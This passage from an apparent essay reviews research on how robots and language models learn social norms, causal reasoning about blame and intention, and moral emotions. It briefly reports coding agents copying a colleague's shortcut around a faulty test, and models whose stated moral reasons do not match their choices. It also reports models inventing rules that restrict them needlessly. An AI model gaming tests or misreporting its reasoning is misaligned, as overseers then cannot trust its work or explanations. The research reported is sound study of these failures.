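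The models also inferred many norms that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were invented and another 29% repeated the instructions for the errand. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but invented a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner had the same fault. NormGym's main score does not penalise invented rules as long as the newcomer still finishes its errand, so a robot with a respectable score might be avoiding much of the common room unnecessarily.

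Li and colleagues tried to train the missing ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 norms for training and keeping 17 for testing. The most successful training combined exercises in choosing a permitted action and in judging whether another agent's move would break the norm. It raised success in the café from 0% to 13.7%, or seven episodes out of 51. The model became much better at the exercises, judging other agents' moves correctly 83.6% of the time, up from 53.4%. But when it had to find a norm for itself, its guesses still barely changed after it saw what others did. Larger models might benefit more, but Li and colleagues did not train any.

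### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues tested newcomers in conversation. Two language-model agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions, and a smaller model joins them. The newcomer can answer more questions correctly if it sees the agents' reasoning, but they share it only when the newcomer's last message followed their hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." Like a table of people going quiet, this sanction gives no hint of what the newcomer did wrong.

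The 48 norms are rules about the wording and format of messages, such as including a dagger symbol, staying under 30 words, ending with "(end)" or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". For each norm, the newcomer goes through 50 questions, at first mostly watching and later mostly taking part.

A newcomer that received only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. But its instructions did not mention a norm and only asked it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. In NormGym, the newcomer is told that the group follows a norm and is asked to infer it. The failure in the debates therefore combines not suspecting that there is a rule with not being able to work it out. In *NormAct*, too, models did much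 better after a broad hint about the kind of rule involved.

Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, a "normative module", that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* makes the message resemble transcripts of the other agents' conversations, without putting any rule into words.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the rule in a sentence or two and then edits the message to fit.
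- *Contrastive* compares the other agents' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for a rule that separates them.
- *Theory of Mind* estimates what each agent believes the norm to be and how strongly it teaches or enforces it, then combines these estimates with the newcomer's own guess.

All four designs helped, but the results depended heavily on the model that ran the module. Averaged over the designs, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm in 69% of its messages, compared with about 35% for GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 8B. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61%, although it never formulates a rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma but only 6% with Qwen.

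Some successes look more like imitation of a pattern than knowledge of a rule. With Direct Edit, Qwen learned to begin its messages with the nonsense word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but did so with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. A learner that had understood the rule "begin with this word" should do about equally well with either word.

The scores also depend on both whether a module learned a norm and whether it could carry it out. The modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as an emoji, 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. Counting words is hard for small language models, and without a comparison in which the newcomer knows the rule, it is unclear how many of these failures came from not learning it. The norm with the highest score, at 66%, was to write at least three paragraphs, which an ordinary answer may do anyway. The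 instructions for the Contrastive module's edits also required plain text without special characters, although about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This may partly explain why the module failed completely on some norms.

### Copying what nobody enforces

A newcomer that imitates everything will follow the norm, but it will also copy behaviour unrelated to the norm. To find out whether the modules did this, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents quirks that the group did not enforce. For example, when the norm is to include a smiley face, one agent might also write everything in lowercase. Copying such a quirk is over-imitation, which means copying behaviour that neither the task nor any norm requires.

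Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied somewhat fewer. But in one debate where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the Theory of Mind module inferred that every response must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the Contrastive module identified "velmish" as the norm instead of the real one, a star.

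Wynn and colleagues then made it harder for the newcomer to copy everything by limiting it to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A selective newcomer would have dropped the quirks and kept the norm. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination. Even with Gemma, the strongest model, both fell by more than half. They conclude that what had looked like norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

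The conclusion fits some modules better than others. Direct Edit was told to make messages consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which included the quirks, so copying them followed its instructions. Direct Edit and Infer + Edit are also given only acceptable messages, so they have no evidence of what the group would refuse. Transcripts full of sonnets may also have contributed to the drop in the costly version by making the norm harder to spot and leaving the newcomer less useful reasoning to learn from, even if it copied none of the sonnets.

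### How children and adults copy

Wynn and colleagues argue that children, unlike their models, imitate selectively. In the usual experiment, described by Schleihauf (2020), somebody gets a reward out of a puzzle box using both a useless action, such as tapping the top, and a useful one, such as opening a lid. Children and adults tend to copy both. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who, after a demonstration, twisted a functionless pin 161 times. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, by contrast, leave out the steps they recognise as useless, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. An animal or machine that copies only what works is efficient, but it would miss every arbitrary norm.

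Children seem to copy useless steps partly because they take them for norms. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which a puppet takes a turn at a box after the child. If the puppet skips the useless step of tapping the box, children often object that it has made a mistake. This suggests that they think everyone should tap it, which is a reasonable guess for a newcomer who has watched a competent adult do so on purpose.

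There is good evidence that children can copy selectively. Preschoolers in an earlier experiment by Keupp and others copied fewer useless actions when copying them had a material cost. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of four- to six-year-olds. The children tended to copy the majority, but not when the majority performed the useless action. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* reports that children also copy differently depending on whether they are learning a skill or a convention.

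Other findings suggest that people are less discerning about what they copy. In an experiment by Zhao (2023), children with an explicit goal of building a tower kept to the actions they had seen, even though this lost them much of their reward. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight and found that over-imitation, the copying of irrelevant actions, was common and increased with age. Adults do this more faithfully than preschoolers, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation even among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, so people do not copy just to please an experimenter.

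The contrast between selective children and indiscriminate models is therefore overstated, and nobody has given children the debate task. One theory of human over-imitation is that people copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary parts later. This policy would be sensible in the debates as long as a newcomer isn't penalized for including a needless star, because leaving out the real norm means exclusion. An average rate of over-imitation can't distinguish this policy from blind copying. A more informative test would be whether a newcomer gradually drops a quirk after its messages without the quirk have been accepted.

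### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more favourable result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced, either leaving by the same door or waiting after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade using a particular door. In one of these cases, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the other agents' pauses.

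The two tests differ in several ways that could matter:

| | NormGym | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Model working out the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| Who has the unenforced habit | All the other agents | Individual agents in a group of two |
| Sanction | A red cross on the offender, straight away | "No response." |
| Cost of copying the habit | Delay or a detour | A few characters, except in the costly version |

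The most obvious explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than any model that ran the modules. But within the debates, the most capable model did not copy less, and better norm-following went with more copying. If greater capability does make models selective, it does so only somewhere above the level of Gemma 4 31B.

The sanctions probably matter as well. In NormGym, a newcomer that walks on without pausing and gets no cross learns that pausing is optional. In the debates, a newcomer can learn that a quirk is optional only by sending a message that follows the norm and lacks the quirk. Until it has found the norm, the others refuse all its messages, so it gets little evidence against a quirk when it most needs it. This makes the debates harder, though probably also more like real life, where people who fall silent seldom explain why.

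NormGym's favourable result also rests on only eight norms, which Li and colleagues chose because GPT-5.6 Sol already found them easy. A model that easily identifies the real norm is unlikely to consider a habit as an alternative. On the full set of norms, with no planted habits, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were still invented. The tests are therefore more consistent than they appear. A frontier model can ignore an irrelevant habit when the real norm is easy to find, but even frontier models infer rules that don't exist. Running GPT-5.6 Sol as a module in the debates would help separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up.

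### What the tests leave out

Neither test involves a physical robot. NormGym supplies every agent's position as coordinates and marks every offence with a cross, so the newcomer never has to decide whether a resident is frowning at it or at something else. *The Imitator Game* (2026) does test robots, but on their ability to imitate.

In both tests, every violation also brings an immediate sanction. In a care home, people let many offences pass, or complain to the manager a week later. A robot then has to decide what silence means, and language models may be bad at this. Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, describes a study by Sunny Rai, Jinyi Kuang and colleagues in which people and six language models predicted how bystanders would react to 450 norm violations. All six models predicted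 disapproval, confrontation or gossip more often than people did, especially where people expected bystanders to do nothing.

A robot with this bias would be too quick to treat silence as permission. In the earlier example of the common-room corner, the robot assumed people punish half of all violations, so its belief in the rule fell to 0.25 when a visitor walked in and nobody reacted. If it had assumed they punish 90%, its belief would have fallen to 0.06, and it would probably have followed the visitor in.

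The norms in both tests also stay fixed, and everyone except planted rule-breakers follows them. Each test of learning involves a single norm, while a care home has dozens, some of which only half the residents follow. A newcomer there has to notice both that a rule exists and when it has lapsed. In NormGym, the models stopped improving their guesses after about 50 steps, which would be a serious weakness if the norm changed at step 100.

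The results are already a little dated. No scores for newer models appear to have been published by early December 2026, and results from other tests are only a rough guide. For example, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes Sumer Vaid's experiments on coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a colleague's accepted shortcut around a faulty test in 84 trials and identified the fault every time, while other models were much more likely to copy the shortcut. But those agents had been told the rule in advance.

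NormGym deliberately uses arbitrary norms so that a newcomer can't rely on prior knowledge, but this also excludes morality, which is the most important omission for a moral robot. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations of moral competence mostly check whether a model's judgements match those of people. Such evaluations don't require the model to learn anything from a community, whereas NormGym tests that learning but not moral judgement. Several of its allocation norms assign seats or doors by social group, and a newcomer gets full marks for working out the rule and following it, even though a decent newcomer in a real café might refuse to.

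## Causal reasoning, counterfactuals and other people's goals

Many of the mistakes in these tests were about causes. A newcomer whose message got no response had to work out which feature of the message was responsible, and the models often chose features that had made no difference. Some researchers think a robot also needs causal reasoning for other moral tasks, such as judging whether somebody used a harm to get what they wanted. Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Cognitive Prerequisites*, argue that machines can't have an effective moral capacity unless they can construct counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened if something had been different.

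### Causal models and the three steps

A causal model describes what causes what. It has variables for facts that could have been different, and an equation for each fact that the model explains. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A is 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not. The equation for the deaths of the five is O₁ = 1 − A, and for the death of the one it is O₂ = A. To find out what pulling the lever would do, one sets A to 1 and calculates O₁ and O₂.

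Counterfactuals about the past are harder to evaluate because much of what happened has to stay as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a three-step method, which Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, explain with a forest fire. In their model, a storm brings lightning and blows dry leaves to the ground. The forest burns if lightning strikes the fallen leaves or if somebody has a barbecue. After a fire, someone wonders whether the forest would have burned without the lightning.

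1. *Infer the background conditions.* The lightning and the fallen leaves indicate a storm. The simplest explanation of the fire includes no barbecue.
2. *Change one thing.* Set the lightning to "no" and leave alone everything that does not depend on it. The storm still happened, and the leaves are still on the ground.
3. *Recompute.* With neither lightning nor a barbecue, the forest does not burn.

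If there was also a barbecue, the third step gives the opposite answer, because the forest would have burned anyway. The answer therefore depends on getting the background right. The second step also differs from learning that there was no lightning, which would be a reason to doubt that there had been a storm.

Pearl's method assigns probabilities to the background conditions. Pereira and Saptawijaya leave out the probabilities and get a yes-or-no answer, partly because people do not calculate probabilities when they reason about counterfactuals.

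### Finding out what drew a rebuke

The same steps apply to the robot that crossed in front of the television with a squeaking wheel and an uncovered tray, and heard somebody sigh. Suppose the home has a rule against crossing, against noise, against uncovered food, or none of these, and the robot assigns the four possibilities equal probability. Residents sigh at half of all violations, and the television programme makes somebody sigh one time in ten. A sigh then follows a violation with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

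In the first step, the robot uses the sigh to update its beliefs about the background. Each of the three rules now has a probability of about 0.31, and the probability that there is no rule falls to 0.06. The robot has almost certainly broken a rule, but it cannot tell which. In the second step, it imagines the same crossing without the squeak. In the third, it works out whether the sigh would have disappeared. This would happen only if there were a rule against noise and the programme had not already made somebody sigh, and the probability of both is 0.31 × 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.26. The probability is the same for the crossing and for the tray, and there is a 0.23 chance that the sigh was only about the programme.

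The robot has to change something to learn more, because its evidence from this one sigh does not distinguish between the three features. If it oils the wheel and crosses again with the uncovered tray, a second sigh lowers the probability of a noise rule from 0.31 to 0.08. Silence raises it only to 0.46, because residents let half of all violations pass. If the robot both oiled the wheel and covered the tray, it could not tell from silence which change had helped. It might do both anyway if it cared more about not annoying people than about knowing why, but then it would be using a tray cover that perhaps nobody wanted.

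Watching others is a poor substitute for testing when features occur together. If the nurses who cross the room always carry covered trays, the robot can't learn from them whether crossing with an uncovered one is acceptable. People have a shortcut for choosing what to test. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that after a bad outcome, people tend to imagine undoing whatever was abnormal. If the robot had crossed the room every day for a month and its wheel began to squeak this morning, people would naturally suspect the squeak.

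Changing one feature at a time fails if the robot broke two rules at once, since the residents would have sighed at either violation alone. Pereira and Saptawijaya face the same problem in a case where two allied countries bomb civilians together, and they solve it by undoing both countries' killings in the same counterfactual. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, each violation would count as part of the cause. If no single change makes a difference, the robot should try the changes together before it concludes that none of them matters.

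It is still unclear whether this kind of reasoning makes language models better at learning norms. Wynn and colleagues end *Reading the Room* by calling for designs that can work out whether the others would still have refused a message if it had lacked a particular feature. None of their four modules tests this. The Contrastive module compares accepted messages with refused ones, but those usually differ in many ways.

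A short experiment could have identified the norm. Suppose a newcomer's accepted message contained a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and exactly one of them was the norm. The newcomer could leave out two of the four in its next message. The reply would show which pair contained the norm, and a second message would show which of those two it was. Each norm came with 50 questions, so a refusal or two would have done little harm. Wynn and colleagues leave to later work a module that decides when to take part and when to collect evidence.

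Their results still suggest that telling a model to infer the rule is not enough. The modules that put a rule into words did worse overall than Direct Edit. With weaker models, Infer + Edit rarely worked, probably because a wrong description in the first stage spoiled the edit in the second. Explicit reasoning about rules helped Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, but that learner chose from a ready-made list of rules, while the models in the debates had to come up with the candidates themselves.

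### Reading norms from what people give up

When nobody breaks a rule, the robot has no sanctions to explain and has to rely on what people refrain from doing. Suppose a plate of biscuits stands on the counter and five residents walk past without taking one. A rule would explain their restraint if they all wanted a biscuit, but if they had just finished lunch, their lack of hunger would be explanation enough.

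Let the robot give a rule against taking the biscuits a probability of 0.1 at first. Somebody who wants a biscuit takes one with a probability of 0.7 if there is no rule. The probability is 0.05 for people who don't want one, and for everybody if there is a rule. The robot's conclusion then depends on what it thinks the five residents wanted:

| Assumption about the residents | Belief in the rule afterwards |
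|---|---|
| All five wanted a biscuit | 0.97 |
| Each was as likely to want one as not | 0.47 |
| None of them wanted one | 0.10 |

A robot that can't infer goals can reach the middle row at best. A resident who reaches for the plate, glances at the kitchen and draws back her hand is more informative than several who walk past, because she shows both that she wanted a biscuit and that something stopped her. The robot also has to know which alternatives people had, because a resident who walked past without seeing the plate wasn't giving up a biscuit.

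Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also rely on this kind of inference, but their learner has to infer only the norms. It predicts the other agents' actions with a planner that has their desire for apples and dislike of effort built in. A robot in a care home would have to infer both tastes and norms from the same behaviour, and a mistake about one would produce a mistake about the other.

Even with the desires supplied, the learner did worst when there were few norms to find. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, it found that norm 57% of the time, and only 6% of the rules it accepted were real. Knowledge of causes would have helped, because an agent that understood that the cleaner kept the river clean would not have inferred a ban on moving while the river was filthy.

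### Means and side effects

A robot that knows the rules may still have to judge acts they do not cover. One principle for such cases is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Under this doctrine, a harmful act can be permissible if the harm is a side effect of achieving something good, but not if the harm is the means of achieving it.

Suppose a care robot needs an empty common room so that it can wash the floor. If it vacuums the corridor and the noise annoys a resident, his annoyance is a side effect, but if it switches off his programme so that he will leave in a temper, his annoyance is the means. Pereira and Saptawijaya distinguish the two with a counterfactual, and count the harm as a means if it is true that "if the harm had not occurred, the goal would not have been achieved." This is true of switching off the programme, because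 if the resident had not minded, he would have stayed and the robot could not have washed the floor.

They implemented the test in logic programming, where a program consists of facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. One of their cases is the Loop, a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track leads back to the five people. A large man is on this track, and his body will stop the trolley. In ordinary words, the program is:

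- the five survive if the trolley hits the man;
- the trolley hits the man if both are on the side track;
- the trolley is on the side track if somebody diverts it;
- the man is on the side track.

The computer starts from the observations that the trolley hit the man and the five survived. It searches for an explanation and finds that somebody diverted the trolley. It then blocks the rule that led to the man being hit, while keeping the trolley on the side track. When it recomputes, the five die. Hitting the man was therefore a means of saving them, so the doctrine forbids diverting the trolley. In the ordinary trolley problem, the side track leads away from the five, so they would survive even if the trolley missed the man. His death in that case is a side effect.

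The test also distinguishes two wartime bombings that kill the same number of civilians. In one, a country bombs civilians to terrify the enemy into surrender. In the other, it ends the war by destroying a military target, and civilians nearby die too. Without the civilian deaths, the first plan would have failed and the second would still have worked.

In a study that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite, 56% of participants disagreed with the verdict on the Loop and thought it permissible to divert the trolley. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends this view with a doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something *in order that* a harm occurs from doing it *because* the harm will occur. To represent her view, Pereira and Saptawijaya add a second counterfactual, "if the man had not been pushed, the trolley would not have hit him." This counterfactual is false in the Loop, where nobody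 pushed him, so the act is permissible. It is true in a variant where the track is empty until somebody pushes the man onto it, and both doctrines forbid the act in that case.

The program's test is a rough stand-in for Kamm's distinction. Her doctrine concerns the bystander's reasons, but the program checks only whether anyone did something extra to put the man in danger, so two bystanders who divert the trolley for different reasons could get the same verdict. Pereira and Saptawijaya aim to show that counterfactuals can express both doctrines, and do not claim to settle the dilemmas. The program achieves that aim, though they had to write a new set of rules for each case.

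Most of the moral judgement goes into writing the rules. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a similar test for intention. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. If a model of the Loop has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, the bystander intended his death. The logic program has the same weakness. If we add the rule that the man dies if the trolley hits him, and run the test on his death, the death counts as a side effect, because it was his body that stopped the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using the single variable for a bystander who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But a robot that wrote its own models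 could excuse almost anything by describing its plans in fine enough detail, so people would have to inspect the model as well as the verdict.

### Measuring blame

Blame comes in degrees, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a way to calculate it. Let a be what the agent did, a′ something it could have done instead, and φ the bad outcome. The first quantity is how much more likely the act made the outcome:

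δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

The second is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent in effort, time, danger or distress. If c is the cost of an action, the blame for φ relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N.

N must be larger than the cost of any alternative, and the larger it is, the less an alternative's cost excuses the agent. The agent's degree of blame is the highest value across all alternatives.

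Suppose a robot carries hot soup through a crowded room, with a 0.6 chance of scalding somebody. Taking the corridor would have lowered the chance to 0.1 and cost 2 units more. With N = 10, the blame is 0.5 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Waiting for the room to empty would have removed the risk but cost 7 units more. This gives 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18, so the blame stays at 0.4, the larger of the two. If N is 100, the corridor gives 0.49 and waiting gives about 0.56. The choice of N therefore affects both how much blame the robot gets and what it should have done instead, and the formula gives no rule for choosing it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this choice somewhat subjective.

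The measure gives sensible results in several cases. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, it assigns him little blame for Tom's death. It also assigns blame separately for each outcome. Suppose that five people will die whatever an agent does, and that pulling a lever would lower a sixth person's chance of dying from 1 to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who doesn't pull it has a blame of 0.8 for the sixth death and none for the other five.

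Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities an agent should have had in mind, rather than the ones it did. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warnings about a drug. For a robot, somebody would have to decide what it should have known about crowded rooms and soup, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

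Other results are harder to accept. In one example, Jones fatally poisons Smith of his own accord. Unknown to Jones, Black was waiting to make him shoot Smith if he didn't. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did, and a calculation that takes this into account gives Jones zero blame for a death he caused and intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody in real life could be certain of Black's success. Groups cause a similar problem. If a fisherman rightly expects everyone else to overfish, his own catch makes hardly any difference, and his blame for the collapse of the stock is close to zero. The same is true of every other fisherman, although together they could easily have prevented the collapse. In a care home, the same reasoning could excuse every employee who left a fire door propped open because the others always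 did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest blaming the group as if it were one agent and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave the details to further research.

The measure also leaves out intention. Under this formula, a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully to blame for the death of the one, although most people would approve of the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blame as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. For a robot, the measure is probably most useful before acting, because it requires only the expected effects of each option. If carrying the soup through the room has a degree of blame of 0.4, the robot has a reason to take the corridor instead.

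### Inferring what other people believe

What people know partly determines how much blame they deserve and what a newcomer can learn from their behaviour. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". A robot could in principle track what every resident believes about every rule, but this would take a lot of work, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan show that it is often unnecessary. Their learner assumes that all the other agents already know the norms, so it can infer the norms directly from their behaviour.

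The assumption fails when the others are newcomers too. In the earlier example of the common-room corner, the robot's belief in a rule rose to 0.87 after twenty people kept out, then fell to 0.39 when a visitor walked in. If it was her first day and nobody had told her about the corner, she was equally likely to walk in with or without a rule. Her entry was then no evidence either way, and a robot that knew this should have kept its belief at 0.87.

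In one experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents and no existing norms to discover. Each learner tried out possible norms and mistook the others' behaviour for evidence of rules that everyone else knew. They came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. The researchers treat this as a model of how norms can emerge without punishment. It also suggests a risk for care homes that buy several robots at once, since robots that learn from each other could end up following house rules that no resident has heard of.

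People can also sanction others because of false beliefs. A resident may scold the robot for taking her glasses when they are in her pocket. Unless the robot considers what she believes, it may infer a rule against whatever it was doing, such as dusting the shelf. The robot needs the same ability, and some idea of why a person might lie, to handle someone falsely claiming to own something, as happened when Baxter was fooled.

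Asking people what they intend is often easier than inferring it. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya review simulations of games in which each player does best by exploiting a cooperative partner. Cooperation became more common when some players could predict a partner's next move from signals and past encounters. When a partner was hard to predict, a player could instead give up a little of its payoff to propose a deal under which anyone who broke their word had to compensate the other player. The simulated agents were very simple, but the lesson also applies to robots. A robot that can't tell whether a resident is saving the chair beside her can ask. It needs a theory of mind mainly when it can't ask or when the answer may be wrong.

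So far, adding such reasoning to language models has brought only modest gains. The Theory of Mind module in *Reading the Room* did well with simple symbols, but overall it did not follow norms better than plain editing. This may be weak evidence about theory of mind in general, because the agents in those debates all knew the norm and never lied about it, so the module had little to infer.

### Language models and moral counterfactuals

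Current language models can discuss causes, means and side effects fluently, but it is harder to tell whether their verdicts depend on these things. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models all judged pulling the lever permissible in the ordinary trolley problem and called their reasoning utilitarian, meaning that it aims at the best overall outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence at only 3 out of 5 and noted that pulling the lever makes a person causally responsible for a death.

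This agreement is weak evidence of causal reasoning. The trolley problem is so widely discussed in philosophy that it surely appears in the models' training data, and a model that only counted deaths would reach the same verdict. Pairs of cases with the same number of deaths but different causal structures would be more informative. For example, one could describe the Loop and then add a heavy rock behind the man that would stop the trolley anyway. The rock changes his death from a means of saving the five to a side effect. A model that follows the doctrine of double effect should therefore change its verdict, even if the story has an unfamiliar setting. A model that rejects the doctrine could keep its verdict, but it should still answer correctly when asked whether the five would have lived if the trolley had missed the man.

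Models' explanations can't replace such tests. *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, the study of 13 models whose stated reasons did not always match their choices, proposes that training meant to align models with human values teaches them how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that produces it in people. It calls this hypothesis "moral ventriloquism". If that is right, a model may write "he would have died anyway" because such sentences are common in good answers, whether or not it has worked out that this is true.

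A robot could divide the work between a language model and a separate program, so that it doesn't rely on the model's own inference. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could translate ordinary language into formal rules, or supply plausible candidates for a norm learner to start from. The program could then calculate the counterfactuals, much as Pereira and Saptawijaya's does. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame, this calculation is quick. The translation is the risky part, because if the model left the rock out of its description, the program would give a precise answer for a situation without the rock.

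### Whether copying would be enough

People learn many norms without any obvious causal reasoning. Children copy what adults do, sometimes including useless details, and few adults could say why they stand as far apart as they do when they talk. People can also make moral judgements without explicit reasons. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a large study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which people's verdicts on trolley cases fitted the doctrine of double effect, although most participants could not justify them. A robot might likewise learn norms well from enough examples. Leibo and colleagues describe people as completing patterns, which suggests that humans do much the same.

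Pereira and Lopes reply that social learning only lets a learner mimic certain behaviours, whereas counterfactuals let it compare possible futures and learn from actions it did not take. The difference matters most in new situations. Suppose a robot has learned from the nurses to knock and wait for an answer. One night it hears a resident fall, knocks, and gets no reply. It has probably never seen a nurse in this situation, so if it has only copied the nurses, it will keep waiting outside. If it also knows that waiting protects the resident's privacy, and can work out what would happen to her if it kept waiting, it has a good reason to go in.

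Still, a good learner can do more with examples than mimic them. A language model trained on accounts of many emergencies would very likely tell the robot to go in. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a way to train language-model agents on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, each with worked reasoning in the style of three ethical theories. The training rewards both the decision and the reasoning, and the agents learned to apply the theories to scenarios they had not seen. This supports the view that reasons carry over to new cases better than verdicts alone, but the agents learned their reasoning from examples too. The study also concerns general theories, so it does not show that an agent could extend the rules of a particular home to new cases.

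Some local rules, such as which side of the trolley the snack queue forms on, can't be worked out by reasoning about causes and have no underlying reason that a robot could extend to new cases. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make a similar distinction between rituals, which a learner may do best to acquire as habits, and rules that people need to state, combine and argue about. They recommend that machines, as people seem to do, follow learned rules in familiar situations and reason about a rule's function only when something unusual comes up. Pereira and Saptawijaya's system could work in a similar way, because it stores conclusions it has reached slowly and can reuse them. In either design, the robot must first notice that a situation is unusual, which can be hard because a resident who doesn't answer a knock, for example, may just be asleep.

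## Moral emotions

A robot may work out that a resident who doesn't answer her door could be hurt, and still carry on delivering the laundry. It needs something besides reasoning to make it act. In people, moral emotions seem to provide much of this motivation. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt divides them into four groups. Contempt, anger and disgust are reactions to others' wrongdoing, while shame, embarrassment and guilt concern one's own failings. Compassion is a response to suffering. Gratitude and elevation, the uplift people feel when they see someone act well, are responses to goodness in others. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin uses this list and considers moral emotions one component of a robot's moral behaviour.

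A robot that scalds somebody might then fetch a nurse, stop carrying hot drinks and move more slowly for a week, as a guilty person might, without feeling anything. The robots, simulations and language models discussed here have at most states that function like emotions, and their developers generally claim no more. Whether a moral agent has to feel anything is a separate, philosophical question.

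### What the emotions do, and what could replace them

People who break a norm often notice it before anyone shows disapproval. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, describe guilt as a way of detecting errors in one's own compliance. Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt* explains that guilt usually concerns a particular act, whereas shame concerns the whole person. Someone can feel guilty about telling a lie and ashamed of being a liar. Guilt is probably more useful to a newcomer, because it indicates what to do differently next time. The two are hard to distinguish, though. Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, objects that one empathy-based theory of how guilt evolved might equally be a theory of shame.

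A machine can flag its own norm violations without any emotion. The program that checked the simulated robot Robby's shopping against written norms did this at every step, but it could only flag violations of norms it already had. Empathy can alert a person to a harm that no rule mentions, such as when a resident winces as a carer straightens her blanket. A robot that could recognise a wince would not need empathy here if it had a standing instruction to stop whenever somebody shows pain. That instruction would not help with harms that people hide, which a sympathetic carer might imagine.

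Guilt also moves people to apologise and make amends, whereas shame tends to make them withdraw. Instead of feeling guilt, a robot could create a new goal whenever it records a violation, such as mopping up the spilled tea and telling a nurse, and keep the goal until it has finished. This might work better than guilt in one respect. Cimpeanu and colleagues mention that people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders, but a robot's goal needn't depend on whom it harmed.

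A third function of guilt is to make promises credible. The essay *Guilt* describes an imaginary lawyer, Mr. Dewey, whom an angel would punish for swindling a client. Clients can then trust him even if they think he is selfish, because the punishment would outweigh anything he gained. Guilt gives people a similar assurance about each other. But promises can also be made credible without emotion, through outside punishment like the angel's, a financial deposit or a contract with penalties. A robot could also let people inspect its program and records, whereas no human can let others inspect their conscience. This would be better evidence than a display of remorse, because a designer can easily make a robot look sorry without changing its behaviour. In simulations of apology, guilt is more likely to evolve when it is hard to fake.

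Indignation makes people willing to punish offences even when punishing is unpleasant or risky. Hadfield and Weingast left open whether people have a taste for punishing, and indignation may be that taste. The agents in the berry games punished without indignation, because the program rewarded them or because they had learned to expect the group's approval. A care robot might need only a rule about which offences to report. Anger can also become hard to control, though according to Cimpeanu and colleagues, people prone to guilt get angry as often as others but handle their anger more constructively.

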